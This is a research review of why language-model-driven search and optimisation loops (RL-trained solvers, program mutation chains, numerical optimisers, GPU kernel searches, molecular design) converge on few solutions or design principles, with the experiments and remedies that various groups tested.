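Drawing more samples doesn't recover the missing solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 answers per problem from GPT-5.6 Sol, enough to give a solution with a probability of 0.5% a 92% chance of appearing. On the two harder levels of the Python task, the model produced an average of only 1.4 and 1.3 different solutions per problem, out of more than 300 known ones. Doubling the draws from 256 to 512 added at most 0.07 solutions per problem. But on the ingredient task, the model produced about five to seven solutions per problem, and new ones were still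 appearing. OpenAI's training methods aren't public, so these figures can't show that reinforcement learning caused the narrowness.

### Training on every solution found

d'Aliberti and colleagues' remedy is to stop relying on the model to rediscover rare solutions. Their training software stores the first correct example of each different solution to a problem, up to 16, and regularly trains the model on all the stored examples with equal weight. A rare solution then keeps getting reinforced even when it no longer appears in the draws. They call the method Re:Max when they add it to MaxRL, a training method that gives more weight to successes when they are rare.

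Compared with MaxRL alone, Re:Max raised average pass@8 on the five tasks by 31 percentage points for the smallest model and 15 points for the largest. The chance that two correct answers differed rose by 0.30 and 0.09, respectively. Adding the same storage to Dr. GRPO also increased both measures, while adding only about 1% to total running time in the timed runs. Ordinary Dr. GRPO still did worse than the version with storage when given 50% more samples during training.

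Part of the benefit comes simply from retaining successful solutions. A version that stored only one solution per problem achieved 58% of the full method's gain in variety over Dr. GRPO. The method can't preserve a solution the model never finds. When d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a larger model on eight human-written Codeforces problems, the method raised the share of passing programs during training by only 1.4 percentage points, so the large gains on ModeBench may not carry over to ordinary programming.

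Changes made after training had much less effect on the small models. For the smallest model trained with Dr. GRPO, the chance that two correct answers differed never rose above about 0.02 at temperatures up to 2. On graph colouring, the version trained with stored solutions reached 0.56 at a temperature of 1.

Changing the prompt also did not increase variety in the small trained models on the equation task. They kept giving a single solution per problem after d'Aliberti and colleagues removed the standard prompt's guidance about the order of operations. But removing the same guidance for GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average number of different solutions among eight correct answers by almost one. The test covered only 16 problems at each of two levels, but it shows that a prompt can cause some of the narrowness, and that a large model may have alternatives that repeated sampling from that prompt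 would miss.

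## What happens when a model revises its own candidates

Unlike repeated sampling, a search loop shows the model its own earlier work, which can narrow the search in two ways. Each rewrite may move the candidate back towards forms the model tends to produce, even without scoring. When candidates are scored, the model may also stay close to the best one so far. Most search systems both rewrite and score candidates, so separating the two effects requires controlled experiments.

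### Rewriting without selection

Gurkan and colleagues studied rewriting without selection. They gave a model a short program and asked for a mutated version, then gave it that version and asked again, for 300 steps. Every valid program became the parent of the next, regardless of quality. The prompt contained the rules of the language and the current program, but none of the earlier programs.

The programs are written in a small language made for steering an agent around a grid. For example, `IF(IS_WALL(LEFT), TURN_RIGHT, MOVE_FORWARD)` makes the agent turn right if there is a wall to its left and otherwise move forward. To separate structure from detail, Gurkan and colleagues also reduced each program to a skeleton, which keeps the control flow and replaces every other element with its category. The skeleton of this example is `IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)`. Changing `LEFT` to `FORWARD`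 produces a new program with the same skeleton.

The main experiment ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small and fast model, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. For comparison, another 150 chains used subtree mutation, the rule from genetic programming that replaces a random part of a program with random new code. A typical subtree chain visited about 270 different programs and 143 skeletons, while the model's median chain visited about 10 skeletons. In 87% of its chains, the model visited fewer than 20 skeletons, so over 93% of the steps in those chains returned to a skeleton that had already appeared.

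The comparison with subtree mutation rules out the possibility that the model's revisions lack variety because the language allows only a few structures. Subtree mutation isn't necessarily the better way to propose candidates, though, since random code is seldom useful.

Some of the repetition could come from the instructions. Of the 50 wordings, 19 specify a small, slight, minor, subtle or incremental change, and a model can reasonably satisfy that by swapping one direction for another. But the other 31 didn't do much better. Starting from the medium-sized program, half of them produced six skeletons or fewer. Small changes also don't have to lead back to the same programs, because 300 of them in a row could make a program very different from the original.

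### The wording that kept finding new structures

The instruction "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" was a clear exception. Gurkan and colleagues ran it and three others 30 times each with the same model and starting program. The table gives the average number of different programs and skeletons after 300 steps.

| What the instruction asked for | Programs | Skeletons |
|---|---|---|
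| Exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 |
| Minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 |
| A slightly restructured program | 44 | 16 |
| A small mutation | 52 | 1.7 |

With the first wording, the model produced about as many structures as random subtree mutation did. The differences between wordings were large compared with the variation between runs, so the result wasn't due to one lucky chain.

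Gurkan and colleagues found the effect of wording hard to predict. Asking for "exploratory modifications" produced 86 to 168 skeletons, but asking for "exploratory alterations" produced only 23 to 39, depending on the starting program. From the smallest starting program, five requests for slight, small or minor changes each produced four programs, while a request for "minor but meaningful" changes produced 41.

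Their full results do contain a pattern, though. The model reached more than 20 skeletons from all three starting programs with only five of the 50 wordings. Two of these were requests for exploratory changes, two for creative ones and one for "structural changes". So the model tended to make larger changes when asked for more ambitious ones, though the exact wording affected how much larger they were. This is encouraging for prompting, but new structures are easier to find in this language than in most engineering problems. The language has only three control-flow operators, and rearranging them takes no new idea, unlike writing a working kernel around an unfamiliar principle.

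The choice of model also mattered. Gurkan and colleagues tried the same four wordings on seven models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. Claude Sonnet 4 collapsed under every wording, with as few as six programs and a single skeleton in a chain. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached up to 301 programs, a new one at every step, and 225 skeletons. The models ranked in largely the same order across wordings, so a wording that works well for one model may do nothing for another. Both models tested with and without reasoning produced more varied programs with it.

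These comparisons rest on one chain for each combination of model and wording, and single chains can mislead. In the first experiment, a single chain with the "exploratory modifications" wording reached 86 skeletons, while later chains from the same starting program averaged 140. Error handling also blurs the comparison, because the software asked a model to correct invalid programs several times and then used a fallback, which was sometimes a different model. The gap between one skeleton and 225 is too wide to dismiss on these grounds, but the order of the models in between is uncertain. None of the seven models is among the strongest of late 2026.

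### Why chains fall into short cycles

Many chains ended up alternating between two programs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had already found the same behaviour in ordinary text. They had models paraphrase a passage, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. If Tᵢ is the text after round i and d is the edit distance between two texts, scaled to run from 0 for identical texts to 1, their measure of two-step repetition is

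τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

On English sentences, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. A direct paraphrase typically differs from its source by 0.68, so the score would be about 0.32 if each text resembled the text two steps earlier only as much as a paraphrase resembles its source.

Wang and colleagues trace the cycles to tasks that can be reversed. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and a model that favours both texts will keep moving between them. They found similar cycles when models translated a text back and forth or repeatedly polished it. Program mutation is also reversible. If the most natural edit changes LEFT to RIGHT, the most natural next edit may change RIGHT back to LEFT. The prompt doesn't include the earlier programs, so the model can't detect the repetition.

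A chain of revisions can get stuck even when each step is random. If each of two programs leads to the other with a probability of 0.98, a chain that enters the pair will take 50 steps on average to leave it. Some of the mutation chains behaved roughly this way. They stayed with one program or a few similar ones for dozens of steps, jumped to a very different program and got stuck again.

Wang and colleagues tried several ways to break the cycles. Choosing at random among four prompts didn't work, and neither did alternating between four models. Raising the temperature made successive texts differ more, but the cycle continued until the text became nonsense. A prompt that demanded more variety in grammar and syntax lowered τ from 0.80 to 0.67. When the prompt also included the previous version and required a text that differed from both that version and the current one, the models settled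 into cycles of three instead of two. Showing a model only its last few candidates could therefore lengthen the cycle without breaking it.

In each round of the paraphrasing experiments, the software generated ten paraphrases and kept the most probable one, which favoured repetition. Keeping a random one instead reduced the cycling with little loss of meaning. But many of the mutation chains also cycled, even though they used ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1.

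The most obvious limit of the mutation study is that it used a toy language. Gurkan and colleagues leave open whether models would behave differently in Python or Java, which they have seen far more of. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) partly answer this question. They asked GPT-5.1 to improve the readability of 230 Java snippets, five times in a row. The model left 45% of the lines unchanged in the first round, 76% in the second and 92% in the fifth. They also made two damaged copies of every snippet, one with meaningless names and comments and one without comments. All three versions started with about three methods on average and ended with about six, and they grew to about the same number of lines of code.

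So a model can revise real code towards a preferred form from different starting points. But code can become readable enough that the model should stop changing it, whereas a request for a mutation has no such stopping point. Prompts focused on naming gave a more telling result, because they could make the model rename things back and forth without making the code any more readable.

### Staying close to the best candidate

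When a loop also returns scores, a model could in principle use them to decide where to look next. Redko and colleagues tested this on numerical problems, where they could compare language models with classical optimisers. The model saw the limits of the search region and a list of all the points it had tried, each with its loss, a score where lower is better. It then proposed another point, up to a total of 50. They tested gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on four sets of problems:

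- 100 functions of two variables, built from random combinations of powers and sine waves
- 100 problems of finding two hidden parameters of a physical system, such as a pendulum
- 48 two-dimensional problems from BBOB, a standard benchmark for optimisers
- 48 five-dimensional problems from the same benchmark

The table compares the language models with CMA-ES, which keeps an updated search state, and with Centaur, a hybrid in which a language model can override CMA-ES's proposals. All figures are averages over the three models. Coverage estimates how much of the search region each method explored.

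| Problems | Model's wins and losses against CMA-ES | Against Centaur | Coverage: model | Coverage: CMA-ES | Coverage: Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 82–18 | 81–19 | 35% | 45% | 46% |
| Physical systems | 40–60 | 33–67 | 22% | 71% | 70% |
| BBOB, two dimensions | 26–22 | 23–25 | 26% | 37% | 35% |
| BBOB, five dimensions | 13–35 | 10–38 | 20% | 41% | 50% |

On every set, the language models covered less of the region on average than either rival method. They performed clearly better than the rivals on the functions, about the same on the two-dimensional benchmark, and worse on the other two sets.

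The coverage measure is crude because one stray proposal can inflate it. It is the volume of the smallest ball that is centred on the average of all the points and contains them all, divided by the volume of the search region. In a square with sides of length 1, a search with 49 points at the centre and one point 0.4 away has a coverage of about 48%. A second measure shows that the language models mostly kept going in one direction. The distance between their first and last proposals, divided by the total length of the path, averaged 0.53 to 0.68, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for CMA-ES. A random walk would score about 0.14.

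Redko and colleagues call this greedy optimisation, and attribute the wins on the functions to the large number of local minima, which let a search heading downhill from almost anywhere end somewhere good. The way they built the problems supports a stronger explanation. The loss is the absolute value of a function F(x, y), so wherever F changes sign there is a curve of points with zero loss. A search can find such a curve without exploring, because it only needs to close in precisely on the nearest one, and local refinement is good at that.

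The search wasn't greedy in every case, though. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best record on the functions, where it beat CMA-ES 89 times out of 100 and covered 71% of the region, compared with 45% for CMA-ES. On the physical systems, the same model covered only 14% of the region and lost to CMA-ES 60–40.

Redko and colleagues attribute the losses on the physical systems to isolated optima, which a search can miss if it doesn't explore. That is plausible for oscillating systems such as pendulums. But a fifth of these problems involve a spring with linear behaviour, for which the error has a single minimum that a search can reach from any starting point by moving downhill. Some of the losses may therefore come from imprecise refinement.

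A larger budget widened the gap between DeepSeek-V3.2 and CMA-ES on five-dimensional problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat CMA-ES on 12 of 48 problems with 50 trials, but on only five with 100. Its coverage rose from 17% to 26%, while that of CMA-ES rose from 41% to 66%. CMA-ES, which updates its search state, gained more from the additional scores than the model, whose weights stay fixed.

Wide coverage isn't enough to produce better solutions either. Redko and colleagues also put the language models inside a tree search that forced them to spread out, which raised average coverage to between 79% and 96%. The plain models still beat the tree-search version by 87 to 13 on the functions and led slightly on the other three sets. The tree search explored new regions too much and improved what it found too little, partly because of how Redko and colleagues had configured it.

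### Asking for Bayesian optimisation

Redko and colleagues tested whether telling a model to explore changes what it proposes. They drew ten random points in a square, gave three models the losses at those points and asked each for five more proposals. They used both the ordinary prompt and a version that added the line "Optimize like Bayesian optimization!" With both prompts, all three models made their next proposal near the best of the ten points, and their written reasoning described following a gradient. Even with the added line, DeepSeek-V3.2 planned a point "near best but slightly different to refine gradient".

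To minimise a loss, a Bayesian optimiser typically tries the point with the lowest μ − κσ, where μ is the estimated loss, σ is its uncertainty and κ is the weight given to that uncertainty. Suppose a point near the best one so far has μ = 0.10 and σ = 0.02, and a point in an unexplored corner has μ = 0.40 and σ = 0.20. With κ = 2, the values are 0.06 and 0.00, so the optimiser tries the corner. With κ = 1, they are 0.08 and 0.20, so it stays near the best point. To apply this rule, a model would have to estimate μ and σ from ten numbers in its prompt, and the added line supplied none of these quantities.

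Naming a method in the prompt didn't make the models follow it in this experiment. Staying near the best point may not have been a mistake, though, because a real Bayesian optimiser can do the same, and the test function was a simple bowl, where moving away from the best point gains little. A one-line instruction is also a weak version of this remedy. A prompt could instead include the estimates and uncertainties, calculated by other software.

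### More than five dimensions

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) introduces Centaur, a method for tuning the training of a small language model. On 30% of the trials, the language model doing the tuning receives a proposal from CMA-ES, a classical optimiser, along with the centre, width and shape of CMA-ES's search distribution. It nearly always changes the proposal. CMA-ES then learns from the result of every trial, including those where the language model made the final choice.

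Their problem has 14 dimensions, one for each setting, including the network's depth, the batch size and several learning rates. Each method had 24 hours of computing, with five minutes per trial, and three runs. The table gives the average best loss and the spread of the proposals (their standard deviation as a share of each setting's range). The starting configuration had a loss of about 0.991.

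| Method | Best loss | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B alone | 0.9904 | 0.035 |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.273 |
| LLAMBO, with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 | 0.252 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.158 |
| Centaur, with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 0.115 |

The language model alone hardly moved from the starting configuration and did worse than random search. LLAMBO, which uses a language model to predict how well each setting will do, spread its proposals far more widely but gained little, because 48% of its trials ran out of memory and crashed, compared with 16% for CMA-ES. A varied search also has to learn which regions to avoid, and LLAMBO's language models learned little from the failures included in their prompts.

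Centaur's results suggest that the language model helps most in a minor role. When Ferreira and colleagues let Qwen choose 80% of the trials instead of 30%, the best loss rose to 0.9902, though they ran this version only twice. A stronger model usually made no difference, as Centaur did about equally well with Qwen models of 0.8 billion and 27 billion weights and with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only Claude Opus 4.6 did better, reaching 0.9739, the best average in the study.

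The form of the task caused part of the language model's narrowness. An agent that could edit the training code directly reached 0.9814 with Qwen and 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6, almost level with the best classical method at 0.9768. Models have learned a great deal about how people write training code, but much less about which of two similar learning rates is better. This is a single task, but a small test in *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) is consistent with it. On four numerical benchmark functions, three language models did worse than classical methods and got worse as the number of dimensions grew, while CMA-ES was still close to the best possible score in ten dimensions.

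### Kernels that ignore the input size

The same habits appear in GPU code. Redko and colleagues asked two models for kernels for three operations, each at ten input sizes. Half of the prompts gave the input size only in the reference code. The other half repeated it at the end, with an instruction to treat it as the main target. The models chose the same parameters about equally often with both prompts and at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.8.

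The most common choice was 256 threads, or parallel workers, in each group on the chip. It appeared in about 80% of the kernels for a combined convolution and in 36% to 44% of those for softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into probabilities. Matrix multiplication kernels varied more, with the most common block size, 32, appearing in about a quarter of them along each of three dimensions.

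Redko and colleagues measured how much slower these defaults are by keeping the code fixed and trying other values at each input size. For softmax on a large input, 256 threads took 1.76 times as long as 1,024, the best setting. For large matrix multiplications, the usual block size took up to 1.68 times as long as the best. On the smallest inputs, the defaults took at most 3% longer than the best settings. The models' defaults are therefore reasonable for small and medium inputs but slow for large ones, and a search that never tries other values won't show how much slower they are.

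Feedback on running times didn't stop the model's proposals from clustering. In another test, gpt-oss-120b and a classical optimiser called TPE each had 50 trials to choose parameters for fixed kernels. TPE found the faster setting on 14 of 18 workloads. On softmax, 84% of the language model's proposals for the number of threads fell in the lowest part of the range, compared with 14% of TPE's.

Revision can also damage working code when the model doesn't know the language well. Redko and colleagues had models improve kernels over five rounds in CUDA, the usual language for NVIDIA chips, and in TVM IR, a much rarer one. On one set of harder problems with small inputs, gpt-oss-120b's share of correct CUDA kernels rose from 33% to 44%, but its share of correct TVM kernels fell from 65% to 35%. Unfamiliarity with the language is a likely cause of the decline, but the two tasks also differ in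 other ways. The TVM version starts from code that already works, so there is more to break, and the model is prompted to keep making a kernel faster once it is correct.

### When staying close pays off

There is evidence that greedy refinement is often the best way to search, which would make it less of a problem. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary search with 15 language models on eight tasks, such as finding short routes through 60 cities and writing rules for packing items into bins. Each run produced 300 candidates, and the search drew parents from the top 20%. They measured a candidate's novelty as its distance from the nearest earlier candidate.

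Average novelty didn't predict the final score. The best predictor was how often a run improved on its best result so far, but this is nearly true by definition, since frequent improvements add up to a high score. Models that made larger changes from parent to child tended to finish with worse scores, but this relationship disappeared once Zhang and colleagues accounted for how often a child beat its parents. Large changes seem to do harm because they usually produce a child that doesn't beat its parents. Novelty did raise the chance of a new best result when the candidates in that round were otherwise close together.

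They also replaced some candidates in a run with candidates from a model that was worse at refinement but about as good at solving the task in one attempt. Results on the route and packing tasks got steadily worse as the weaker model's share grew. The two models could also differ in other ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of refinement.

This is a good reason for a search loop not to reward distance for its own sake. Mistral 7B, one of the weaker models, kept producing novel routes that were no better than the old ones. But the models in the study, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, and many small rearrangements can improve a route through 60 cities. A kernel search may instead depend on a single working candidate that uses a different principle, and one such candidate would hardly change a run's average novelty.

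## Many candidates, few design ideas

Counting distinct candidates or averaging their novelty doesn't show how many design principles a search has tried. In *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026) therefore measured principles directly in searches for molecules, network nodes and GPU kernels. In more than half of the runs they could assess, the best candidates shared a few principles and progress stopped with much of the budget unused, although a far better solution was already known.

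### Choosing a principle, then a candidate

Ran and colleagues describe each proposal as a choice in two steps. The loop first picks a principle p, then fills in a candidate x that follows it. If Hₜ is the history of the search at step t, the probability of a candidate is

q(x | Hₜ) = Σₚ q(x | p, Hₜ) P(p | Hₜ)

P(p | Hₜ) is the weight on a principle, and q(x | p, Hₜ) divides that weight among the candidates that follow it. The formula shows how a search can be both varied and narrow. In principle-level collapse, the weights settle on a few principles while the candidates within those principles keep changing. A language model doesn't literally work this way, since it writes one token at a time, and nobody can observe the weights.

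An attention kernel, for example, can process a whole sequence in one block, or split it into chunks, process them in parallel and merge the results. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of proposing the first design and a 1% chance of proposing the second. Of 200 proposals, about 194 will use a single block and about two will split the sequence. The 194 may all be different programs, but varying their details doesn't make the model propose the split design more often.

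### Telling a stuck search from a finished one

A search that has found an excellent solution should narrow, so Ran and colleagues also look for signs that the narrowing did harm. They report strong support for collapse only when a run's best candidates rely on the same few principles, its progress stalls with at least 30% of the evaluations left, and its best result is far worse than a known reference solution. Without the last sign, they say collapse is not established. When a run shows that sign and only one of the other two, they usually report limited support.

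| | Molecules | Residence-hall network | GPU kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations per run | 5,000 | 10,850 | 200 |
| Candidates examined | Best 50 | Best 50 | Fastest 10 |
| Narrow | At most 3 effective scaffolds | At most 31.9 effective nodes | At most 2 effective routes |
| Stalled | Score rises by at most 0.01 more | Error falls by at most 1% more | Closes at most 10% of the remaining gap |
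| Large gap | Score below 4.3, reference 4.699 | Error at least twice the reference | At least twice the expert kernel's time |

The molecular score adds up five properties, including resemblance to known drugs and ease of synthesis, each scaled from 0 to 1. A molecule's scaffold is its rings and the chains that link them, without the side groups. In the network task, the model picks five of 217 nodes, and the average state of those five should track the average of the whole network. The kernel task covers three forms of attention and a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token to a few of many small networks. A kernel's route is how it divides up the computation. For each problem, a language model assigned each kernel to one of at least six listed routes.

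These measures are proxies for principles, and the network measure is the loosest proxy. It tracks how evenly a run uses the nodes, but a run could rely on a few nodes because they are the right ones.

Most of the runs used ExLLM, an evolutionary search that keeps written notes on what has worked. Ran and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5-35B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, usually with five runs per task, and also with the older GPT-4o on the molecule and kernel tasks. They tested three other optimisers on some of the tasks. ReEvo has the model reflect on earlier results, MCCE combines several models and trains one of them during the search, and PiEvo keeps an explicit list of principles and chooses among them by Bayesian optimisation.

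### How often the searches got stuck

| Task | Runs | Strong support | Limited support | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 40 | 23 | 13 | 4 |
| Residence-hall network | 25 | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| GPU kernels | 96 | 53 | 18 | 25 |
| All | 161 | 89 | 37 | 35 |

Ran and colleagues' headline figure is that 78.3% of the runs gave at least limited support for collapse. The 55.3% with strong support is more informative, because a run can count as limited support without narrowing. On the residence-hall network, for example, Qwen's five runs still used about 99 effective nodes at the end, but four of them count as limited support because they had stalled far from the reference. Both percentages depend on which tasks were chosen and how many times each was run, so neither is an estimate of how often such searches collapse in general. Both also exclude 28 kernel runs with GPT-4o or Gemini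 2.5 Flash that produced too few working kernels to judge.

The contrast between candidates and principles is clearest in the kernels. Across the four main models, the fastest ten kernels had an average effective number of routes between 1.03 and 1.14, so nearly all of them divided the work in the same way. But their code still varied, and two kernels from the same run differed on average in 55% to 72% of their five-token sequences with three of the models, and in 31% with Sonnet. An engineer who looked only at the code would have thought most of these searches were still exploring.

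The ten fastest kernels could share a route because that route is fast, even if the search keeps trying others. Ran and colleagues checked this by looking at the 20 most recent working kernels instead. Among 82 ExLLM runs, the number meeting all three conditions fell only from 49 to 46, so the recent kernels were nearly as narrow a set as the fastest ones.

But narrowing hardly distinguishes the good kernel runs from the bad ones. Of the 80 runs with the main models, 79 were narrow by this definition. On one attention task, Sonnet and Qwen had similar numbers of effective routes (about 1.2 and 1.1), but Sonnet's best kernels took 0.76 times as long as the expert's, while Qwen's took 44 times as long. Six of Sonnet's 20 runs met all three conditions, compared with 17 of GPT-5.4's. For kernels, the diagnosis therefore depends almost entirely on whether a run was slow and had stalled. A search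 that settles on one route can do very well if the route is good and the model can implement it.

The molecular searches with the main models began with 39 to 43 effective scaffolds among their best candidates and ended with 1.2 to 2.6. Some decline is inevitable when a search starts from varied molecules and keeps the highest scorers, but all 20 of these runs also finished below 4.3. About 83% of GPT-4o's proposals were new, compared with 12% to 34% for the four newer models, and its average best score of 4.19 was higher than any of theirs. But in each of its five runs, the ten best molecules shared a single scaffold.

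### How a loop can narrow itself

ExLLM puts the model's notes into later prompts, so a rule written early can restrict the rest of the search. One of GPT-5.4's notes on the residence-hall network was to "keep 143 fixed". DeepSeek's notes required every candidate to come from a list of eight nodes, which allows 56 of the about 3.8 billion possible sets of five. These are selected examples, and Ran and colleagues didn't test whether deleting the notes would have widened the search.

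The kernel runs give more systematic evidence of how alternatives disappear. Not counting each run's first route, a new route appeared 186 times. For each one, Ran and colleagues compared its first kernel with the fastest kernel so far, then counted how many more kernels the run produced on that route.

| First kernel on the new route | Cases | Never tried again | Median number of later kernels |
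|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than the best so far | 73 | 3% | 59 |
| Up to twice as slow | 69 | 23% | 5 |
| More than twice as slow | 44 | 36% | 1 |

The pattern was the same among routes that appeared with at least 50 attempts left, so slow routes arriving too late isn't the whole explanation.

A slow first kernel is a poor guide to how fast a route can get. The expert's route appeared in 18 of these cases, and in 16 of them its first kernel was slower than the run's best. Yet the route produced the run's fastest kernel in 11 of the 18. One Sonnet run began on this route with a kernel almost four times slower than its best, wrote 63 more, and ended with one that took two-thirds of the expert's time. Another run's first attempt at the route was 2.3 times slower than its best, and the run never returned to it. Still, many routes that start with a slow kernel never become fast, and we can't tell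 from these counts how often a run abandoned a route worth keeping.

In *K-Search*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the same tendency and present a search designed to avoid it. A language model keeps a tree of possible changes, each described in words, and ranks them by promise. The system then tries to implement the top-ranked change until seven attempts in a row bring no improvement, so one faulty program can't eliminate an idea. On the same four kinds of kernel, with 120 evaluations per run, K-Search's kernels averaged a score of 56, where 100 means the speed of the expert library. Kernels from OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, averaged 27.

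That is a large gain, although K-Search's kernels still rarely beat the library. We can't credit the repeated attempts alone, because K-Search also plans its changes differently. In one run, the planner deleted the idea of splitting the sequence into parallel chunks, then restored a version of it and applied it to a kernel that had improved in other ways. The final kernel came from that branch. So a principle can also look weak because the search tried it before the changes that make it useful.

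PiEvo shows that a search can get stuck on a bad principle even if it keeps a list of principles. It revises the list when results differ from its predictions, so a principle that predictably produces mediocre molecules doesn't trigger a revision. In one run, about 90% of the last 1,000 proposals followed a strategy based on large rings, while the best score stayed at 3.90. PiEvo's molecules had about 31 effective scaffolds on average, but this measure can overstate the variety of design ideas because molecules with many different scaffolds can follow one strategy.

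### Where narrowing did no harm

Searches narrowed on two control tasks, but none of the runs counts as collapsed, which shows why the gap to a reference matters. The first task uses a network of 62 dolphins, small enough for a computer to check every set of four nodes and find the best. Each model's average error with ExLLM came within 5% of the optimum, and one PiEvo run found the optimum. The second task is RMSNorm, a simple operation that rescales a list of numbers. In 24 of 25 runs the fastest kernels had at most two effective routes, but every run produced a kernel that took less than half the expert kernel's time.

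On the other tasks, the diagnosis depends on how good the reference is, and the molecular reference is questionable. *MOLLM* (Ran, Wang and Allmendinger, 2025), an earlier version of the ExLLM paper, reports a score of 4.699 only for searches that began with the 100 best molecules in a database of about 250,000. From a random start, all nine methods in the paper averaged between 3.92 and 4.28, including a genetic algorithm and a Bayesian optimiser that use no language model. The average scores in the collapse study are in about the same range. A score below 4.3 is therefore normal for this task and provides little evidence about language models in particular. The reference is still attainable, since some later runs in the collapse study matched it when they had a hint.

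Expert engineers wrote the reference kernels, and a search with 200 attempts may fall short of them because the kernels are hard to write. Sonnet succeeded on one of the attention tasks, so the gap can be closed there, but a weaker model might not be able to close it by exploring more.

The exact cut-offs matter less than the references. For the 82 ExLLM kernel runs, increasing the limit on effective routes from 1.5 to 3 raises the number of collapsed runs only from 47 to 50. The definition of a long plateau matters more. Requiring half the budget to remain instead of 30% lowers the count from 49 to 36. Some runs also fall just outside a limit, such as a molecular run with 3.01 effective scaffolds against a cut-off of 3.

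These results don't establish that narrowing caused the plateaus. The plateaus could instead have caused the narrowing, because a search that can't find anything better will fill its list of best candidates with small variations on what it has. The results also don't separate the effect of the loop's selection from the model's own tendencies. Gurkan and colleagues observed narrowing without any selection, but they leave open how selection and the model's tendencies interact. A direct test would run the same search with and without some protection for less successful principles, and compare the final results.

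### The same observation in KernelFoundry

*KernelFoundry*, a paper from Intel, comes close to running this test but doesn't. It assumes that repeated refinement behaves like a greedy local search, in which models propose variants of recent successes and settle too early. Redko and colleagues measured similar behaviour on numerical problems, but the Intel team uses it to justify their design without measuring it.

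KernelFoundry sorts working kernels into 64 kinds by how they access memory, restructure the computation and coordinate parallel work. It keeps the fastest kernel of each kind, so a new kernel can only replace a slower one of the same kind. The paper argues that the stored set therefore cannot collapse. The search does keep every kind it has found, but a kind stays empty if the model never writes a kernel that fits it.

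On 20 tasks, KernelFoundry's kernels ran an average of 2.06 times as fast as the standard PyTorch versions after ten rounds, compared with 1.48 times for OpenEvolve's. After 40 rounds and some extra parameter tuning, KernelFoundry reached 2.73, while OpenEvolve reached 2.54 in 40 rounds. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the store, because OpenEvolve has a similar one. In separate tests, the Intel team removed two other parts of the system, but not the store.

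One of those tests is relevant to prompting. KernelFoundry records which kinds of change have worked, then uses this record to choose parents and to write suggestions, such as adding a shared-memory layout. Without this guidance, the average speedup after 20 rounds fell from 2.54 to 2.18. The suggestions, the choice of parents, or both may explain the difference.

### Adding variety to the search

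Ran and colleagues also tested five of the usual responses to a stalled search, which they call diversity injection. Three were separate changes to ExLLM on the molecular task: raising the temperature to 1.3, having the model make about a tenth of its proposals without a parent molecule, and letting it search literature and databases on the web. The fourth had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash propose candidates together, and the researchers counted MCCE as the fifth. The first row of the table gives the ordinary ExLLM runs with the four main models for comparison.

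| Method | Runs | Strong support | Limited support | Not established | Average best score | Effective scaffolds at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ExLLM | 20 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 4.028 | 1.9 |
| Some proposals without parents | 20 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 4.048 | 2.4 |
| Web search | 20 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 4.108 | 4.7 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 15 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 4.086 | 1.8 |
| Two models | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4.165 | 1.3 |
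| MCCE | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4.288 | 1.7 |

Of the 65 runs with added variety, 73.8% still showed some evidence of collapse, and 53.8% showed strong evidence. Across all 40 runs in the main molecular comparison, which include MCCE, the figures were 90% and 57.5%. Only four of the 65 runs scored above 4.6. Of the 17 in which collapse was not established, nine had reached 4.3, and the other eight were still below it but had neither narrowed nor stalled for long.

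Among the ExLLM variants, web search changed the diagnosis most, reducing the number of runs with strong support for it from 16 to 9 out of 20. It raised the average score by only 0.08, less than the typical variation between repeats, so it widened the search more than it improved the results. The higher temperature raised the average by about 0.04 over ordinary runs with the same three models, which exclude Sonnet because its temperature can't be changed. The two models together did no better than GPT-4o alone, which averaged 4.190. MCCE had the best average and usually kept improving until late in the run, but it also trains one of its models, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of mixing models.

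These methods were active from the first proposal, so the experiment tests whether they prevent collapse, not whether they can free a search that is already stuck. The change to parentless proposals was also mild. Even so, the results fit the two-step formula. Most of the changes made proposals more varied but did nothing to help the search keep a different principle.

### Supplying a better principle

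If a search is stuck because it lacks a good principle, supplying one should help it progress. Ran and colleagues wrote hints that described the idea behind each reference solution without revealing the solution. For molecules, the hint recommended compact amides with a small ring containing sulphur or another non-carbon atom. They gave this hint either from the start or after 40% of the budget had been used. The table shows the average best score over five runs.

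| Model | No hint | Hint after 40% | Hint from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.998 | 4.699 | 4.699 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.975 | 4.485 | 4.617 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.047 | 4.021 | 4.264 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.091 | 3.994 | 4.020 |

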